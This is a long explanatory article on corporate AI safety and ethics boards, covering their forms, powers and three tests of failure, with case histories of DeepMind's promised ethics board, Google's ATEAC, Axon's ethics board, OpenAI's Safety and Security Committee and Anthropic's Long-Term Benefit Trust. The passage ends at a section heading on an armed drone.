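# Why industry AI safety boards fail: the record of voluntary oversight bodies and what gives a board power

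## What is an industry AI safety board, and when has one failed?

An industry AI safety board is a standing group that oversees or advises on the safety or ethics of a company's artificial intelligence (AI). Such groups have many names, including ethics board, advisory council, review committee and trust. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". In practice, "ethics board" and "safety board" mean the same kind of body.

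Companies began promising such boards in 2014, when Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind, which had asked for one. Since then Google has closed an outside council after nine days, and most members of a board at Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras for police, have resigned in protest. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI models, have gone further by giving oversight bodies formal powers over product releases or over seats on the board of directors. Nearly all of these bodies are voluntary, so a company can usually close its board unless it has signed away the right to do so.

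### Who decides in a company

Shareholders usually elect a company's board of directors. As Anthropic explains in an account of its own governance, the directors choose and oversee the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the leaders hire and manage the employees. Each group can therefore replace the people directly below it. But many directors work part-time and rely on management for their information, which Schuett and colleagues identify as a weakness.

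A panel of outside professors and campaigners has no place on that line. It doesn't elect directors, employ engineers or approve products. Even if its members are right that a product is dangerous, the chief executive may release it anyway. Most such boards are advisory, so the company can ignore their conclusions without breaking any rule. A board's decision is binding only where a contract, the corporate charter or a law obliges the company to carry it out, so a safety board has to be given its power by someone who already has some.

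### Five forms

An outside advisory council brings in experts who keep their own jobs and meet a few times a year. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) had eight members and planned four meetings a year. Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board had eleven members and met officially twice a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting attended.

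An internal review committee consists of employees, who usually serve on top of their main work. Microsoft's Aether committee, with about 20 members, advises the company's leadership. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversees the laboratory's human rights policy and, according to Schuett and colleagues, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Employees find things out more easily than outsiders, but senior managers or directors can disband the committee whenever they like, and members who argue for unwelcome measures could lose their jobs.

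A committee of the board of directors is a group of directors to whom the full board delegates a task. Unlike the members of other kinds of safety board, they already sit on the company's line of authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-known example. Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported from the company's filing for a stock-market listing that the committee had two members in October 2026.

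A legally separate body is tied to the company by a contract or a block of shares. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds a trust, and the trust funds a limited liability company that contracts the members of Meta's Oversight Board, who rule on what may stay on the two platforms. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is tied to the company by shares. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special class of stock that, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), would let them elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

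The last form is a body that several companies share or that a government convenes. The closest example of a shared body among leading developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The United States Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in 2024, with up to 35 members from companies, universities and government. The board advised the Secretary of Homeland Security on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, but it was not responsible for reviewing any company's models.

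### Safety teams are not safety boards

A safety team is a group of employees who do safety research or testing. A company can close its safety team and create an oversight body at the same time, though press reports often treat the closure of a team as the end of a company's oversight. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems more capable than people, and its directors created the Safety and Security Committee. The terminology adds to the confusion. When the committee was restructured four months later, Fortune (2024) reported that "an independent board" would run it, although its members were OpenAI's own directors.

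Teams still matter because a board learns most of what it knows from staff. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their protest to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies because these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety. They complained that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the committee kept all its powers but now hears less from staff. The three have a stake in the dispute, and their letter gives only their side of the dismissals.

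Outside evaluators are also different from a safety board. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company to examine its models and safeguards. They test and report within an agreed scope, but are not a standing body that oversees the company.

### A ladder of powers

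Safety boards differ most in what they are allowed to do when they disagree with the company. Their powers, roughly from weakest to strongest, are as follows.

1. To be informed. The board receives briefings, documents or a seat in the room. This can amount to very little. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, on the four embedded assessors: only two seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages.
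2. To be consulted. The company asks for the board's view before it decides and stays free to ignore the answer. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) limited that board to duties "solely advisory in nature".
3. To publish. The board may tell the public what it advised. Axon's board issued two annual reports, and Google's council planned to publish summaries of its discussions. Publication gives an advisory board some leverage, since Schuett and colleagues count public outcry, resignations and staff protest among the pressures that work without legal force.
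4. To delay or block. The board can stop a release or reverse a decision. OpenAI's committee can halt the release of a model, and Meta's Oversight Board can override the company's rulings on individual posts.
5. To appoint or remove directors. The board chooses some or all of the people who choose the chief executive. Anthropic's trust holds this power.
6. To impose penalties. The board can fine the company or make it pay damages. Schuett and colleagues note that a contract could attach penalties to disobedience, but also that the company could still disobey and accept the liability.

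Enforcement power, the ability to penalize a company that disobeys, begins at the fourth step. None of the safety boards in the table below can fine a company. The closest arrangement is OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), which sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but a state official, rather than a safety board, can take them there.

A board can hold a strong power without holding the lesser ones. Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors, yet NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the listing documents that lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly. OpenAI's committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). However, the nonprofit's board as a whole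 holds the right to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee cited in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, thought that right much weaker than it looks, because in October 2025 the two boards had the same members apart from the committee's chair, and directors are unlikely to remove themselves.

### Three tests of failure

An outsider can check three things about any safety board, and each catches a different kind of failure.

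Under the closure test, a board has failed if somebody shut it down or its members abandoned it. This test is the easiest to apply because closures can be dated. It is also crude, because a government may close a board while cutting committees generally, as happened to the Homeland Security board, and such a closure is weak evidence of the quality of the board's advice.

The bypass test asks whether the company made a decision within the board's remit without putting it to the board. Applying the test requires a written remit and a decision that can be dated. Schuett and colleagues report that nine of the eleven members of Axon's board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. On that account, the board fails the test. An override differs from a bypass because the company hears the board's conclusion and then acts against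 it. This is allowed if the board is advisory, but it breaks a rule if the board's decision is binding.

The trace test is whether anyone can point to a decision that came out differently because of the board. It is the most informative test but the hardest to apply, because a board with no visible effect may have changed decisions in private. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's committee, told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee can request delays until the company meets certain conditions. He declined, for confidentiality reasons, to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory", citing a lack of evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

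Weissman's inference goes further than the evidence allows, but the burden of proof he sets is reasonable, and Christiano, a member of the committee, seems to accept something like it. Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) urged the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does have one traceable result, which is that OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the company was adopting its recommendations in five areas, including a change to the committee's own independence. It remains unclear whether the committee has had a traceable effect on releases.

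A board can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a fictional company, Larkfield, asks six outside experts to review every new model before release. They meet each quarter for four years, and in the second year they persuade Larkfield to drop a feature that clones a caller's voice. In the fourth year Larkfield sells a model to hospitals without showing it to them. The panel passes the closure test because it still exists and the trace test because it changed a company decision, but it fails the bypass test. If Larkfield then disbanded the panel, the panel would also fail the closure test but still pass the trace test, because the voice feature would still be gone.

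### The bodies and their fates

| Body | Form | Dates | Highest power held | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board that DeepMind asked Google for | Never made public | Promised in 2014 | Never made public | Google never named its members |
| Google's ATEAC | Outside advisory council | 26 March to 4 April 2019 | To be consulted; planned to publish | Closed after nine days |
| Axon's AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board | Outside advisory council | Three years, to June 2022 | To publish | Nine of eleven members resigned |
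| Axon's Ethics & Equity Advisory Council | Outside advisory council | From late 2022 | To be consulted, on some products | Newly formed in 2023 |
| Microsoft's Aether committee | Internal review committee | Active in 2023 | To be consulted | Running in 2023 |
| DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee | Internal review committee | Active in 2023 | To review releases and policy | Running in 2023 |
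| Meta's Oversight Board | Legally separate body | Active in 2023 | To override content decisions | Running in 2023 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Legally separate body | From 2023 | To appoint and remove directors | Active in October 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Committee of the board of directors | From 28 May 2024 | To halt a release | Active; new member in September 2026 |
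| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board | Convened by a government | April 2024 to 7 March 2025 | To be consulted | Terminated |

Sources differ by a day on when Google's council ended. Android Authority's *That week-old Google AI ethics council?* (2019) gives 5 April, but Google's note on the original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), is dated 4 April. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) also dates the company's statement to 4 April, and adds that the council was due to hold its first meeting that month.

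The Homeland Security board lost its members before it was formally terminated. A memo of 20 January 2025 cancelled all memberships of the department's advisory committees at once, according to TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move*. Pandagle's *DHS Director Puts a Stop on All Advisory Committee Membership* named the AI board among those affected. The board formally existed until 7 March, the effective date in the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), which the government published on 13 March.

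OpenAI's committee has kept its name while gaining power. When OpenAI (2024) created it, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. In September 2024 it gained the authority, shared with the full board, to delay a release. The October 2025 agreements with California and Delaware included the power to halt a release, though Kolter described them as largely confirming what the committee could already do.

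Anthropic announced that appointees of its trust had become a majority of its directors when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates the announcement to 14 April 2026. A vacancy later interrupted that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October, counted seven seats, four of them the trust's, with one of those four vacant. That left three trust appointees among six sitting directors, and Anthropic's chief executive would have decided a tied vote.

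## What became of the safety board that DeepMind asked Google for?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory, in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million and promised a board to oversee the ethics and safety of its technology. That board seems to have met only once. DeepMind's founders then tried for years to move the laboratory partly out of Google's control, but the talks failed in 2021.

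The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, so the book gives the founder's side in unusual detail. Hassabis refused several interview requests for Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, published in the Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019, which relies on 25 other sources, most of them anonymous. The two accounts differ on how much the board mattered.

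### What Google promised

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale. He wanted Google's money and computing power but also wanted DeepMind to remain a separate entity in London. The founders won a promise about military use. Hassabis has said that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, quotes this statement in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

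A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies signed a separate contract for the safety board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the sale, and that senior London barristers drafted it. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. The same person said that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep its most valuable and dangerous technology from Google.

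If Hodson's source was right, the board had much more power on paper than an ordinary advisory board. But the agreement applied to AGI, which did not exist, so it would have given the board nothing to decide while Google was putting DeepMind's existing work into products. Someone would also have had to judge when a system counted as AGI, and Google would have had a strong interest in the answer.

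Outsiders could not check any of this, because for years neither company would say who sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from the earliest days. Another source told Hodson that all three founders were members. If so, the board that was supposed to protect the public from a dangerous technology included the people building it. The founders probably saw no contradiction, since the main danger they had in mind was a parent company taking over the technology.

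### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met in August 2015, nineteen months after the sale, at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk took part, and the meeting ended without a conclusion. Later that year he helped found OpenAI, a laboratory that competed directly with DeepMind.

TIME reported in 2024 that the ethics board met only once, which fits Mallaby's account. That is harder to reconcile with Hodson's sources, who in 2019 described the board as a working legal safeguard. Both could be right if the contract stayed in force after the members stopped meeting. DeepMind would then have kept a legal claim over a future technology while nobody oversaw its current work.

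The meeting also exposed a difficulty in choosing members. A safety board for an advanced laboratory needs people who understand the technology and its dangers, and in 2015 some of the best-qualified people were rich enough to start a laboratory themselves. A member worried by what he heard could respond by building a competitor. Musk had warned about AI before the meeting, so it may not have caused him to help found OpenAI, but his decision gave Google and DeepMind a reason to be wary of convening a similar group again.

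According to TIME, Google's AI Principles took the board's place. Google adopted this company-wide ethics policy in 2018, almost three years after the SpaceX meeting. The principles ruled out AI likely to cause overall harm and weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. However, they allowed Google to build a technology that might cause harm if Google concluded "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Unlike a board, the policy had no members who could object to that conclusion. Google set up an outside council in 2019 but closed it after nine days.

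### The plan for a separate company

DeepMind's founders meanwhile pursued something stronger than a review panel. In August 2015 Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. The founders proposed making DeepMind another, with its own board of directors. Three of the board's nine seats would go to DeepMind, three to Alphabet and three to independent members.

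This would have changed who held power, since directors, unlike a review panel, can overrule management. Neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could have won a vote without at least two of the independent directors, so Alphabet could not have forced DeepMind to hand over a technology, and DeepMind's founders could not have ignored Alphabet. Much would have depended on who chose the independent directors and whether Alphabet, as the owner, kept the right to change the board.

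By 2016 the proposal had reached a term sheet, a short outline of a deal written before the full contract, which usually leaves both sides free to walk away. Google objected that AI had become central to its products. DeepMind had looked like a separate research venture in 2014, but Google now expected to use the laboratory's work in its main business, and a separate company might refuse to supply that work or might charge for it.

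The founders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion, but they still had to find investors for the other $4 billion. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million, or roughly $360 million, in 2017. At that rate, $5 billion would have covered its losses for more than ten years, but the cost of training AI systems was rising quickly, so the money would have run out sooner.

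Reports from the time confirm the general aim. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) also lists a partial spin-out among the options. Mallaby's account is the main source for the number of seats and the sums of money.

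### The health panel

While these talks went on, DeepMind set up a different kind of safety board for one part of its business. In February 2016 it launched DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led. Its main product, Streams, was meant to warn doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse. The work required confidential patient records, so Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology.

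The panel reported publicly on the division, and its members owed DeepMind no duty of confidentiality. Julian Huppert, its chair, argued that this freedom delivered "more radical governance" than one member, Mike Bracken, had expected. But the panel could not compel DeepMind to do anything. Bracken asked Suleyman to give it the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board without being part of its management. According to several people familiar with the event, Suleyman scoffed, and Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company had no recollection of the incident.

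Huppert and Bracken wanted different things from the panel. A director can vote against the management but must usually keep the company's secrets, while a member of Huppert's panel could criticize DeepMind in public but had no vote. Public criticism can help patients worried about their records, because the health service can cancel a contract if it learns of a problem. But the criticism works only if the panel finds out in time and DeepMind is the one making the decision.

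In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and news followed five days later that DeepMind Health would become part of Google's health work. The decision came from above DeepMind, which seemed to have had little warning. Documents released under freedom of information law show that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied to Hodson that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would move without the hospital's consent, and that Google could not use the data for its other services.

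The panel ended with the move. Google, DeepMind's owner, had not created the panel and had no obligation to keep it, so the panel's independence from DeepMind did not protect it. It fails the closure test, although it left published reports, which the 2014 board never did. It is unclear whether it also fails the bypass test. The move changed the whole basis on which the panel had worked, but Hodson does not say whether anyone consulted its members beforehand.

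Patients had one safeguard from outside the company, the UK's information commissioner. This public regulator found that one of DeepMind's partner hospitals had broken the law in handling patient data, and it did not need agreement from DeepMind or its panel to do so.

### The end of the talks and DeepMind's bargaining power

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that negotiations for more autonomy had ended and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. According to The Verge, Parmy Olson, who reported the story for the Wall Street Journal, identified this body as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had explored different structures over the years and still had both "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

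In 2014 DeepMind's founders wanted a board that could keep their technology from Google, but in 2021 Google's own executives became the reviewers. DeepMind also had an internal review committee. No outsider had a vote in either body.

DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games, so Hassabis could have refused to sell until every term was settled. He used that position to obtain the review agreement and the military promise, but he seems not to have obtained a working board with named members, a schedule and a remit that covered DeepMind's existing technology. After January 2014 Google was DeepMind's only shareholder, and the founders could ask for these things but no longer insist on them.

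DeepMind's founders still had some leverage in 2016. That year DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in a match that 280 million people watched. Many of DeepMind's researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would have hated to lose them to Facebook or Apple. OpenAI had just shown that a new laboratory could attract researchers and rich backers. A threat by the founders to leave with much of their staff would have been believable, particularly with Hoffman's pledge behind it.

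The founders probably didn't carry out such a threat mainly because DeepMind depended on Google. DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017 and earned £54 million that year from other Alphabet companies, so leaving meant losing both its funder and an important customer. The founders could have taken people with them, but Google would have kept the company and presumably most of its technology. They also had a financial reason to stay, since a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date on which they could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hodson doubts that money mattered much to Hassabis, who valued it mainly as a means to build AGI. Google's computing power is therefore a better explanation, because losing it would have delayed AGI, the goal that the safety arrangements were supposed to protect.

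Hassabis had another chance to ask for an independent board before Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in 2023. He considered leaving Google before the merger, according to reporting by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. He stayed and ran the merged laboratory. The merger gave him more influence over Google's AI, but there is no sign that he asked for a board again then.

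### Hassabis's conclusion and the reply to it

Hassabis came to believe that governance structures do not deliver safety. He told Mallaby, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", meaning through rules that would hold even if the parties did not trust each other. He later put his energy "into creating real trust — trust that was actually useful". He wanted to be in a position to help decide safety issues when they arose.

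Hassabis's own experience gives this view some support. The formal board met once and made no decision, and one of its members later helped start a competitor. Years of negotiation over the spin-out also failed, while his standing inside Google kept him in charge of its most advanced research. An insider also learns of problems earlier than an outside board can, and can settle many of them without a vote. Hassabis still supports some outside checks. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he proposed an industry-funded standards body to test new models.

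Turner replies that the seat at the table should have produced something by now, and his main evidence is about military work. In February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing new AI principles that no longer prohibited weapons and surveillance. In 2026 the Pentagon asked AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms to limit those uses and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later Google signed a deal that reportedly had fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. Turner says the deal contained no binding concession to the employees who had objected.

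Turner also lobbied Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had publicly opposed the use of AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He wanted Dean to threaten to resign, which he thinks could have stopped the deal. Dean left in August 2026 for a different reason, to start a company in which Google will invest. Turner concludes that society cannot rely on well-meaning people to stand firm, and calls for "binding contracts, independent auditors, and review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved", and eventually legislation.

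This argument has weaknesses. Turner resigned over the deal and did not see the negotiations, so he can't know what Hassabis or Dean said in private. He admits that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. One contract is also a small sample, although Turner chose it as the clearest test he could imagine. He asks when ethical influence would work if it failed there.

In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to end military access to its technology and create a new governance body to prevent such access in future. Three months later Google had done neither, according to four people who spoke to TIME. By then Google had sold cloud services that included DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. Google said its contract with Israel was not directed at highly sensitive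 or classified military work. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance.

The fate of the military promise can support either man's view. If the acquisition agreement really contained the promise, then a written contract failed to stop Google from selling DeepMind's technology to militaries, as Hassabis's view predicts. But Google owned DeepMind after the sale, so DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent to enforce the contract, and no outsider seems to have had the right to sue. The review agreement had the same problem. Their failure is good evidence against secret agreements between a company and its owner, but weak evidence against a board whose decisions someone outside the company can enforce.

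Hassabis's alternative also lasts only as long as he keeps his position. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In a memo for Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis said he would keep working with Pichai on AGI strategy and advising DeepMind's leaders. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that some employees wondered whether he would keep any real influence. He may keep a great deal, but it will come from Pichai's trust in him rather than from running the laboratory.

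### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

Three weeks after that change, news emerged that Google would also move a safety team out of DeepMind. The team of about 90 people assesses the risks of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, including whether the models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team would join Google's global affairs organisation in early September, bringing it closer to the people who lobby governments for the company. The Wall Street Journal first reported the move, based on an internal email, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

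Some employees fear that the team will lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models. A Russian-language report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, describes assurances from DeepMind executive Helen King about the team's access, computing power, headcount and freedom to publish outside the company. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an automated news digest, adds that the teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind.

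The reports describe a planned move and the worries it caused, so they cannot show whether the team's work has suffered. Distance from the engineers could help, because a reviewer who reports to the head of a laboratory may hesitate to delay that laboratory's products. But global affairs has its own interest in the results, since an alarming assessment of Gemini makes it harder to argue Google's case to governments. Google used to argue for keeping such staff near the models. In 2024 its *Building for our AI future* announced that the research division's Responsible AI teams were moving into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

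The larger dispute is about how separate DeepMind still is. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that several engineers feared the long-standing firewall between the laboratory and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disagreed and said that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. In 2014 the founders asked for research autonomy and also for a say over what Google did with the results. No independent body at Google now has such a say.

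## What did the outside ethics boards at Google and Axon change?

On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a group of outsiders who would advise the whole company on AI ethics. He cancelled it on 4 April, before it had met, and it never affected a product. Axon, a much smaller company that sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, kept an outside ethics board for four years and often followed its advice. The board changed several products before most of its members resigned over a plan to put armed drones in schools.

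### Google's council of eight

Five of the council's eight members were academics. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon studied the economics of privacy, Bubacar Bah worked on the mathematics of machine learning in South Africa, and De Kai in Hong Kong and Joanna Bryson in Bath were computer scientists. Luciano Floridi taught philosophy at Oxford. The other three were William Burns, a former United States deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

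Walker wanted the council to use its four planned meetings to consider difficult questions under Google's AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. But the council had no power over products, and Google did not promise to consult it before a release. Its eight members had other jobs and would have had to keep up with a company that launched AI products all year, while relying on Google for most of their information.

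Employees objected to James almost at once because of her views on gay and transgender people, immigrants and the environment. Nearly 2,500 of them signed a petition for her removal, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying the council was not the right forum for him to work on fairness and rights in AI.

Google had presented the council's range of opinions as a strength. Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics at the research institute Data & Society, replied that by choosing James for "viewpoint diversity," Google had neglected the people automated classification was most likely to harm. Google had a reason to include conservatives, since its products serve people of every political opinion, but transgender employees had good reason to doubt that James would weigh their interests fairly if Google asked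 her about a system that sorted people by sex.

Walker explained the closure by saying that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". He added that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. His note did not mention James or the petition.

The employees had asked Google to remove one member, James, but it closed the whole council. Dropping only James would probably have brought accusations of bias from conservative politicians, while keeping her would have prolonged the dispute with staff. Closing the council avoided both problems, and Google could do it easily because no release depended on the council's approval and no contract protected it. The employees had more influence than the council because Google needed their work.

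### What outside experts wanted from a better council

After Google closed its council, MIT Technology Review asked specialists in AI and ethics what the company should do differently. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, wanted companies to publish how they choose members and exactly what those members may do. Ellen Pao, who founded the diversity group Project Include, thought it was a huge mistake not to tell people whom they would be serving with. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, pointed out that the council had only one philosopher, and compared it to a council on AI law with one lawyer.

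Others objected to how the council would have worked. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that engineers revise continually. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, wanted Google to pay communities to review the products that affect them. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said the council needed authority to refuse projects.

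Gregory's proposal would have made the choice of members even more contentious. Almost 2,500 employees protested against one member of a council that could only advise. If the council had been able to cancel projects, politicians, customers and investors would also have had a reason to fight over its seats. Adam Greenfield, who writes critically about technology, expected that no advisory panel, whoever sat on it, would stand in the way of market demand.

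Axon's board offers a partial test of these ideas because it had many of the features the specialists wanted. It published its rules and reports, reviewed individual products early, and helped choose its own members. But it had no authority to refuse a project.

### How Axon's board worked

Axon set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in 2018. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's job was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". Full meetings usually lasted two days, and Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly took part. Members received fees and travel expenses, though some refused the meeting fees or gave them to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to help staff the board and prepare its first report.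 The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, was an original member of the board and later chaired it.

The board's operating principles were six commitments by Axon. The most important was to give the board a chance to discuss the pros and cons of any technology Axon was considering that had substantial ethical risks. Axon also promised to talk with the board before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain its algorithms, training data and security measures. Employees with worries could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team or to a board member who acted as ombudsperson. The principles included no penalty for breaking them.

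Members of Axon's board signed limited non-disclosure agreements that barred them from discussing products in development but let them speak freely about anything Axon had made public. In its first year, the board reported that Axon had never refused a request for information.

Some campaigners distrusted Axon's board from the start. In April 2018 about forty civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to the board asking it to permanently rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras and to include people from heavily policed communities. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join the board declined, some partly because of the non-disclosure agreements.

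### The advice that Axon followed

The first major recommendation from Axon's board concerned face matching, which identifies people by comparing their faces with a database. In a June 2019 report, the board concluded that the technology was too unreliable for body cameras, which move and often film in poor light. It also performed worse on people of colour, women and young people. The board asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* announced Axon's agreement the same day. The board did not object to software that only detects faces so that police can blur them before releasing a video.

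This decision ruled out a possible future product rather than one Axon was about to sell. Axon had told the board that nobody at the company was working on putting face matching into a product, and batteries at the time could not support continuous scanning through an officer's shift. The promise still had some value, because Axon was the largest producer of body cameras in the United States and would have to explain itself publicly if it changed its mind.

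The board also said it would reconsider face recognition once the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. The forty civil rights groups had asked for a ban no matter how accurate the technology became.

The board had a clearer effect on two other products. In October 2019 it published 15 recommendations on automated licence plate readers, which record the plates of passing cars. Axon then adopted nearly all of the board's advice on Fleet 3, an in-car camera system, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. In 2020 Axon built a feature that let members of the public send captured social media posts to the police as evidence. Board members worried about privacy, faked videos and excessive policing, and Axon disconnected the feature. This is the board's most traceable achievement because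 Axon had already built the feature.

Axon also hired a vice-president of community impact, set up a coalition of community leaders, and added the board's method for weighing costs and benefits to its product development. Most of the evidence for the board's influence comes from the board itself and the Policing Project, both of which had an interest in showing that their work mattered. But nine members still credited Axon with several of the changes in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), when they were resigning in anger and had little reason to flatter the company.

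### A year's review of an armed drone

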